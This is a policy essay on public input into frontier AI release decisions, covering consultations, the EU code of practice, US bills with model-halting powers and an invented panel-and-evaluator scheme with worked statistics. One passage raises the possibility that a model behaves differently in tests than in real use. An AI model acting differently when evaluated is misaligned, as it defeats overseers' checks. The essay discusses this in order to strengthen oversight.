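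Anthropic ran an earlier experiment on its constitution, the principles it uses to train its Claude models. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles and voted on them. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version and found that the model was less biased than a comparable one and about as capable.

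The exercise had a much smaller effect on Anthropic's products. The company added one principle from it, on respect for disabled people, to the constitution for Claude 3 in 2024. When Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, it said it had sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. Experts may well spot problems the public would miss, but they are a poor substitute for the public on questions of value.

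Meta gave its participants more information. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss online how chatbots should behave. The participants talked in small groups and could question experts. Stanford measured how the discussion changed their opinions, but it is hard to trace any particular Meta product decision to the forum.

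In all of these exercises, the public was asked about design, not about whether to release a particular model. The equivalent for the bus company would be asking who should check the fines but not whether to buy the cameras. OpenAI's consultation was substantive on design, and Anthropic's was to a small extent, because both companies changed something in response.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of eight experts on well-being on the same day that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The council therefore could not have advised on the policy in any organised way before it was announced. Some participants in the Model Spec exercise had wanted such content, and OpenAI had said that allowing it fitted its intentions but needed more work.

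The Wall Street Journal later reported that the advisers had unanimously opposed the feature at a meeting in January 2026. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get around the age checks. OpenAI delayed the launch, and in March the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the feature indefinitely. But staff and investors had reportedly objected too, and the age checks weren't reliable enough. The advisers had no power to force the decision, and it is impossible to tell from outside the company how much they influenced it.

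The case also shows that the answer depends on which outsiders the developer asks. The adults who asked for the feature wanted it for themselves, while the psychologists and other experts were thinking of vulnerable users and children. A developer that hears both groups and then chooses which to follow can usually find support for what it already wants to do.

Polls give developers some evidence of public opinion. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites one poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, and another in which 63% favoured a pause. But respondents didn't have to say how long a delay they would accept, or which benefits they would give up for it. A citizens' assembly, which the political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed for AI, would have time to discuss both questions.

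### What the rules require

The European Union has the strongest powers over releases. Its AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can show that they comply by signing a code of practice published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. They must also have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

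The code gives affected people a much smaller role. It mentions interviews with lay people, surveys and community consultations as ways to gather information about risks, but a signatory can choose other methods. The Act separately requires a rights assessment, but that duty applies to certain organisations that use high-risk systems, not to the developer of a general model.

Drafting the code was itself a consultation, in which nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Independent experts chaired the work and published three drafts before the final version. But in April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the big model developers had received privileged access, including their own workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups had far fewer chances to speak.

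Holding separate meetings with developers is reasonable, since they know which tests are possible and have to carry them out. But they also have the most to gain from weaker rules. The chairs could have reduced suspicion by publishing what developers asked for in those workshops and which requests had changed the text.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, relies on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks, report serious incidents and disclose how much they used outside evaluators. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explains that companies design their own precautions and publish the evidence because they have much of the expertise, and the government then checks their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules.

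The state can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer that writes that it "will" consult the public before each release risks a fine if it doesn't, but one that writes that it "may consider" consulting is probably safe. For a company that could earn more than $1 million by launching a day earlier, even a guaranteed fine would cost less than the delay.

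A developer may have more to fear from the US president than from either law. In September 2026, according to Austin, Donald Trump threatened frontier companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. At the end of the month, their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves, described in its text as "morally binding". The next morning, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, revealed that it was investigating several signatories.

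Outside influence therefore doesn't always favour caution. The most powerful outsider in this case wanted faster releases, and the accord gives affected people no way to reply. It does appear to let the companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which they had said competition law discouraged.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they reportedly hope to launch by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The companies took the idea from FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

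Austin points out that a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, whereas no agency would supervise the new authority. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Common standards could still help METR and other evaluators, for example by guaranteeing them minimum access. But the authority's powers to enforce its standards are still unknown, and developers would pay the body that certifies their auditors.

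### Why companies limit outside input

Developers most often cite secrecy, and for some information that is a good reason. A detailed account of how a company trains models faster would help its competitors and could speed up the race that METR worries about. Test results on biological weapons could help someone build one. Companies can reasonably limit such material to a few people.

Competition also makes developers reluctant to delay releases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed safety thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several frameworks therefore let a company take its competitors' behaviour into account. A public consultation could create the same disadvantage if it delayed only some companies' releases, which is an argument for a rule that covers every developer.

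Some people at the companies defend flexibility, arguing that rigid commitments can distort how staff assess risk. For instance, a promise to pause at a certain test score gives staff a reason to interpret the score generously. This is a serious objection to writing detailed safety measures years in advance, but a much weaker one to asking people's views, since a company can listen without promising what it will do.

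None of these reasons explains why companies don't ask the public how much risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI sets its threshold for catastrophic misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figures are at least 10 times higher for casualties and at least 100 times higher for damage, and no engineer can say which company is right. A company could ask the public where to set the threshold without revealing how it trains its models.

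Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Many people might accept that trade, as they do with cars, depending on what the bad things are, how likely they are and who would suffer them. But the people who would suffer them have had little chance to say whether they accept it.

Researchers have paid this question little attention too. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) review unsolved problems at every stage from planning to mitigation, but leave out communication and consultation to keep the project manageable, even though international risk management standards include consultation in every stage. A developer that wanted to consult properly would therefore have to borrow most of its methods from other fields.

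## Designing outside input for a frontier model release

The consultation procedure for a mine or a motorway would need adapting for a frontier model. The definition of substantive consultation stays the same, but the timetable, the participants and the treatment of documents have to change.

| Difference | Why the older procedure fails | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| New models arrive months apart | A French public debate lasts four to six months, and by then the next model may be ready | Consult on general limits once a year and apply them to every model |
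| Some details are secret or dangerous | A full public test report could help competitors or someone building a weapon | Show evaluators everything, and publish the limits and the conclusions |
| The affected people are everywhere | Nobody can write to everyone who might receive an AI-written scam | Choose people by lot, with some places for groups at higher risk |
| Staff use a model before its release | Harm can begin before any public decision | Start testing before wide use inside the company |
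| Nobody can recall open weights | An order to stop comes too late | Set stricter limits and release in stages |
| Often no authority approves the release | Objectors can appeal only to the company | Name a body that can order a hold |

Some developers release open weights, meaning they publish the files that make up a trained model so that anyone can download and run it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off or add a filter. It can't do this to copies that thousands of people have downloaded, and those users can remove the safeguards. Publishing weights is therefore harder to reverse than installing bus cameras, and closer to burying nuclear waste. A developer could first offer access to the model on its own computers for six months, then publish the weights only if nothing serious went wrong.

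A model's use inside the company also needs attention. Ziosi and colleagues cite researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for deciding when to allow it.

Several American proposals would let the federal government stop a model. A Senate draft would do this and also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Secretary of Commerce and extend it to a model's development and internal use (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

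The wording of the trigger matters as much here as it did in the GDPR. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said governments should be able to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the draft bill Anthropic was circulating by October would let a judge in Washington halt a model only if the risk was also imminent. The June wording could cover a model that might help someone build a weapon in two years' time, but the October wording might not.

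### Technical questions and public questions

Testers with deep access to a model are the right people to judge how dangerous it is. They have no special authority on how much danger people should accept, which is a separate question that the public can settle before any particular model is ready.

Other industries already set risk limits first, and engineers then work out whether a design meets them. In American aviation, a government agency limits failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours. Ziosi and colleagues also cite the UK's nuclear limits, under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

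Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, such as whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. These thresholds are a poor measure of how likely anyone is to be hurt. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both define a catastrophe as roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That sets how bad the harm must be, but words such as "material" and "imminent" don't specify how likely it must be.

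The FRONTIER Act also mixes the two questions. Under the act, licensed verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier may be able to estimate the chance of an engineered epidemic, but has no expertise in how many new medicines would justify that risk, particularly if the people who get the medicines are not the ones who catch the disease.

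A hypothetical test shows where the technical work ends. Evaluators want to know whether a model helps untrained people with a dangerous laboratory task, so they give 120 volunteers a harmless version of it. Half the volunteers may search the web, and the other half may also use the model. The evaluators calculate how many percentage points the model adds to the success rate, with a 90% range to allow for chance. The model passes if the top of that range is below a limit. If 10% of people succeed with the web alone, two possible limits would work roughly like this:

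| Limit | Chance that a model that gives no help fails | Chance that a model that adds 20 points passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | More than 40% | Almost zero |
| 20 points | About 3% | About 5% |

A statistician can calculate this table but can't say which row is better. The stricter limit would delay many harmless models for everyone waiting to use them, while the looser one would let through about one dangerous model in 20. Testing more volunteers would reduce both errors but would take time and money.

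The public also needs to decide on the total risk, because a limit for each model can hide it. Suppose five companies each release four models a year, and each model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe in its first year:

20 × 1/10,000 = 1/500

People might accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 but reject a risk of 1 in 500. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar problem with companies that compare a new model only with their last one or a competitor's. Each increase in risk looks small, even as the total keeps rising.

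Xiyue's (2026) blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* divides the work in much the same way. A citizens' assembly is well suited to setting values and acceptable risk, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes access to dangerous information. Xiyue suggests that an assembly set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency.

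The two kinds of question overlap. Evaluators make a value judgement when they choose which dangers to test for, and the public can't choose a sensible limit without knowing how often the test is wrong. So the public should be able to add to the list of dangers tested, and evaluators should have to explain their error rates.

### A hypothetical system

The following example is invented. A country has five frontier developers. One of them has annual revenue of €10 billion and releases a model every three months. A new law sets up a public panel, assigns external evaluators to each developer, requires developers to respond publicly to the evaluators' findings, and lets a regulator order a hold on a release.

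| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January to March | The panel meets and sets risk limits |
| April | Parliament may change the limits by a public vote |
| 1 May | The limits take effect |
| 1 September | Evaluators receive the autumn model |
| 15 September | Wide use inside the company may begin if early tests raise no alarm |
| 13 October | Testing ends, after six weeks, and evaluators publish a summary |
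| 20 October | The company publishes an answer to each finding |
| 27 October | The company may release the model unless the regulator has ordered a hold |
| November | The panel reviews the year's decisions |

The panel has 120 members. An independent organiser chooses 100 of them by lot from the whole population and 20 from groups at higher risk, such as hospital patients and fraud victims. Members serve for two years, and half are replaced each year. They meet for ten days a year and are paid €200 a day. At these meetings they question developers and critics, and see what current models can do. Parliament can overrule the panel because its members are unelected, but it has to do so openly.

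The regulator assigns the evaluators and pays them from a levy on the developers, so a company can't pick a lenient one.

| Part | People | Yearly cost | This company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public panel | 120 members and an organiser | €1.5 million | €0.3 million |
| Evaluators for this company | 20 | €6 million | €6 million |
| Regulator's unit | 10 | €2 million | €0.4 million |
| Staff who answer findings | 5 | €1 million | €1 million |
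| Total | | | €7.7 million |

That is about eight cents for every €100 of revenue. The delay costs far more. Testing, answers and the regulator's decision take eight weeks, and the company would have spent four weeks on its own tests anyway. If a new model brings in an extra €25 million a week, the cost per release is:

(8 − 4) × €25 million = €100 million

The company can still release four models a year, because its staff can train the next one during the tests, but each model arrives four weeks later. Some of the €100 million is business it would have taken from competitors, who now have to wait too.

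### A routine release

This year the panel chose the 20-point limit for the laboratory test. It also decided that evaluators must be 95% sure that a model takes a seriously harmful action without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.

In the autumn, 6 of 60 volunteers succeed at the laboratory task with the web alone and 7 of 60 with the model. The difference is 2 percentage points (range −8 to 11), so the model passes. It also takes no harmful action in 3,000 simulated tasks. A model that took one in every 1,000 tasks on average would get through 3,000 without an incident only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%), so the test is just large enough to rule out a rate that high. The result is reliable only if the model behaves in real use as it does in tests, and the evaluators say so in their summary.

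They also report nine smaller problems. The company fixes six before release and gives a date for fixing another. It disputes the remaining two and publishes its evidence. One of the disputed problems is that the model too readily helps people write messages in a relative's name. The company replies that carers often need this, and adds a warning only when the message asks for money. The regulator has no reason to order a hold, and the company releases the model on 27 October.

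### A serious disagreement

The evaluators receive the next model on 1 February. This time 6 of 60 volunteers succeed with the web alone and 15 of 60 with the model. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a range from 4 to 26, so the model fails.

On 22 March the company answers that the true effect could be as small as 4 points, that a competitor already sells a similar model, and that its own staff would notice and ban anyone who tried this. The panel has already decided that uncertainty counts against release. The competitor's model doesn't justify release either, because the limits apply to every company, but the regulator should now have that model retested. The company could be right about monitoring, since nobody was monitoring the volunteers' accounts, and evaluators can check this.

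On 29 March the regulator orders a 45-day hold on public release, which will end early if the model passes a new trial, twice as large, with monitoring and any new safeguards switched on. The company adds a filter. In the new trial, 12 of 120 people succeed with the web alone and 17 of 120 with the model, a difference of 4 percentage points with a range from −3 to 11. The regulator lifts the hold on 6 May, a week early. The hold has lasted 38 days and cost the company about €136 million.

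The new trial wouldn't have justified publishing the model's weights, because anyone with the weights could remove the filter. If the company had planned to publish them, it could instead have offered the model only through its own computers.

The length of the hold comes from the FRONTIER Act, under which a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90. The government can renew an order only on a fresh finding, and the developer can demand a quick hearing at which the government must justify the order. These are good protections against an indefinite ban. But the bill allows an order only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which this model might not pose. The invented law instead lets the regulator act when a model fails a limit known in advance, and a judge can more easily check whether the model failed it.

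The managers may still think that 20 points is too strict for a model that would speed up medical research. They can argue this to the panel the following January, when no particular launch depends on the answer. The panel can also allow exceptions in advance, such as for approved hospital laboratories during an epidemic.

### How the system could become token

Each part could continue to operate without influencing any release.

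| Part | How it could become token | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Public panel | The organiser offers only limits that every current model already passes | The options in the briefing papers, and how existing models score on each |
| Evaluators | The company gives them an early version, or the real tools only in the last week | Access logs, and the fingerprints of the tested and released models |
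| Public answers | The company writes long replies and changes nothing | A dated list of changes to the model, set against the findings |
| Hold | The regulator never uses it, or lifts it before the company meets the conditions | Published reasons for every decision, including decisions not to order a hold |

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's files, and it changes if anyone alters them. Comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released models takes seconds and reveals no secrets. If a company fixes a problem after the tests, the fingerprints will differ for a good reason, so the company should explain the change and let evaluators repeat the relevant test.

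An auditor should also look for commitments the company made before 13 October. If it had already promised the model to a large customer for 14 October, the evaluators' findings were unlikely to delay the release. The bus company's supplier contract revealed the same problem.

A newer way to reduce the panel to a token is to replace its members with software. The essay series *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, includes a critique of using AI simulations in place of citizens. A company could ask 10,000 simulated residents about a risk limit in an afternoon, for almost nothing. But simulated residents bear none of the risk, and the developer may have built the model that generates their answers. The simulation might still be useful for testing whether a question is clear.

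### Expert review, self-regulation and legislation

Expert review alone would be cheaper and still find most technical flaws. It would be enough if everybody agreed on the limits. Otherwise, the experts or the company must choose them, and a disagreement about values can look like one about evidence. In the example, the company and the evaluators could have argued for months about whether 15 points was too much.

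Industry self-regulation can start soonest because it needs no law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that companies signing the September accord agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor check them, and create a board committee to read the auditor's reports. These steps are useful, and the accord leaves room to make them law later. But an auditor who confirms that the controls work hasn't shown that the company chose an acceptable level of risk. A company can also leave a voluntary agreement when a competitor gets ahead.

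Ordinary legislation has the best claim to legitimacy, since voters can remove the people who pass it. A legislature could set the risk limits itself, without a panel, which would be simpler and reasonable for limits that rarely change. But frontier models change every few months, and a legislature that passes one AI law may not return to the subject for years. Some of the American bills would also stop states from setting stricter rules in the meantime. The invented system still needs legislation, because only a law can give the regulator its power and make every developer wait. Parliament delegates the yearly choice of limits but can overrule it.

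### Landemore's global assembly

A national panel leaves out most of the world's people. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier companies and national governments.

The essay appeared on 23 September, shortly after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development and promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Landemore and Tang doubt that this will be enough, because American companies and officials argue that if they slow down, China will win. Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. All the hunters prefer the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a hare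 instead.

With invented numbers, suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 6 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. A country should slow down if:

chance that the other slows down × 10 > 6

It therefore has to be more than 60% confident in the other. Evaluators can raise that confidence by reporting what companies are doing. But Landemore and Tang argue that a rival government won't trust evaluators if the companies engage them and set the risk limits they apply. It also needs a witness that all sides find credible, and the assembly would fill that role.

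The argument depends on the payoff a country gets from racing while the other slows down. If that payoff were 12, the country would do better by racing even if it fully trusted the other. No witness could change that, and only penalties or a different view of the dangers would help. Landemore and Tang believe a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but the proposal works only if the governments in Washington and Beijing believe it too.

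In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for giving randomly chosen citizens a role in governing AI. In August 2026, Landemore proposed three stages at different speeds in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. Chatbots would first ask people around the world what AI should and should not do, and produce a draft within months. People would then correct the draft in online discussions with each other. Over several years, national assemblies and finally a global one could approve or replace the result.

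The early stages are technically plausible. In 2025, according to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. In 2022, Meta brought together almost 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss harassment in virtual reality. These exercises show that companies can reach large numbers of people, but not that the answers affect what companies do. Landemore also admits that chatbot users may be unrepresentative and that models tend to understate the diversity of human values when they summarise opinions.

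The August plan relies on the companies' own chatbots, but the September essay calls for independence from the companies. The two are compatible only if someone outside the companies writes the questions and checks the summaries.

A global assembly would hear from many more of the affected people than the hypothetical national system would, and it could address the race between countries, but it would take longer and have less power. Landemore expects its final document to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. The assembly would still need evaluators to tell it what was happening inside data centres, and members from countries that punish dissent might not speak freely.

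A global assembly could set outer limits every few years, and national panels could tighten them. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) notes that the United Nations has created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which could receive the results. The practical work has barely begun. In September 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to connect community assemblies with international negotiations, was still designing a toolkit for running the assemblies.

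### Delay and foreign competition

Four weeks may be a long wait for someone who needs a new model. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help hospitals repair their systems before criminals attack them. The law should therefore exempt small updates and let the regulator allow limited use during a hold, for example by the people who maintain hospital software. It should also give the regulator a deadline, so that the regulator can't block a model by doing nothing. In the example, the company may release the model on 27 October if the regulator hasn't acted.

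Competition within the country is easier to deal with because the limits apply to all five developers. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A national law removes that pressure among domestic companies. It can also apply to foreign companies that sell in the country, so domestic developers don't lose their home market to a competitor that skipped the tests.

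The law can't stop people from downloading open weights published abroad, or a foreign government from using a model that failed the test at home. If foreign developers were only four weeks behind, routine testing could erase the country's lead, which would be a serious loss if the lead matters for defence. Parliament could let the armed forces use a held model under separate rules, but it should make those rules public. Competition gives much less reason to avoid the panel, because the panel finishes its work months before a model is ready and delays nothing.

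### Public competence and capture

To set a limit for the test, 120 randomly chosen people have to decide how many harmless models they would delay to stop a dangerous one. Most of them had never heard of the test, but a good facilitator can explain that choice in an afternoon. They don't have to design the test or interpret a model's answers about laboratory work. DemNext's *New Paper* says public bodies and others have run more than 1,000 assemblies of this kind, and that growing evidence suggests they produce well-reasoned recommendations. DemNext promotes assemblies, but it acknowledges that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale.

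A poll would be cheaper, but Frazier (2026) warns in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only a broad indication of what people think about different proposals.

A better reason to doubt the panel's choice is that whoever briefs the members may steer them. The organiser can test for this by splitting the 120 members into two groups and having different experts brief each one. If one group chooses 10 points and the other 12, the briefing probably made little difference. If they choose 10 and 40, the experts have largely made the decision, and the whole panel should hear both sets of experts before it votes again.

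Every part of the system is at risk of capture, in which the companies gain control over the people who are supposed to check them. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of government by lottery, argues that random selection shields a panel from capture. It does protect the members, because nobody can choose them in advance, but it protects the organiser and the experts much less. Evaluators may hope for a job at the company they are testing. A two-year ban on taking one would help, though it would also make good evaluators harder to recruit. The FRONTIER Act would require a congressional watchdog to report every year on whether verifiers were still independent of the industry.

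The government can misuse the system too. A minister could hold back a model because its developer had criticised the president, or let one through because the developer was a donor. Fixed limits and published test results make both easier to detect. The law should let the developer challenge a hold in court, as the American bill does, and let the panel or a patients' group challenge the regulator's decision not to order a hold. If only developers could sue, the regulator would have a reason to decide doubtful cases in their favour.
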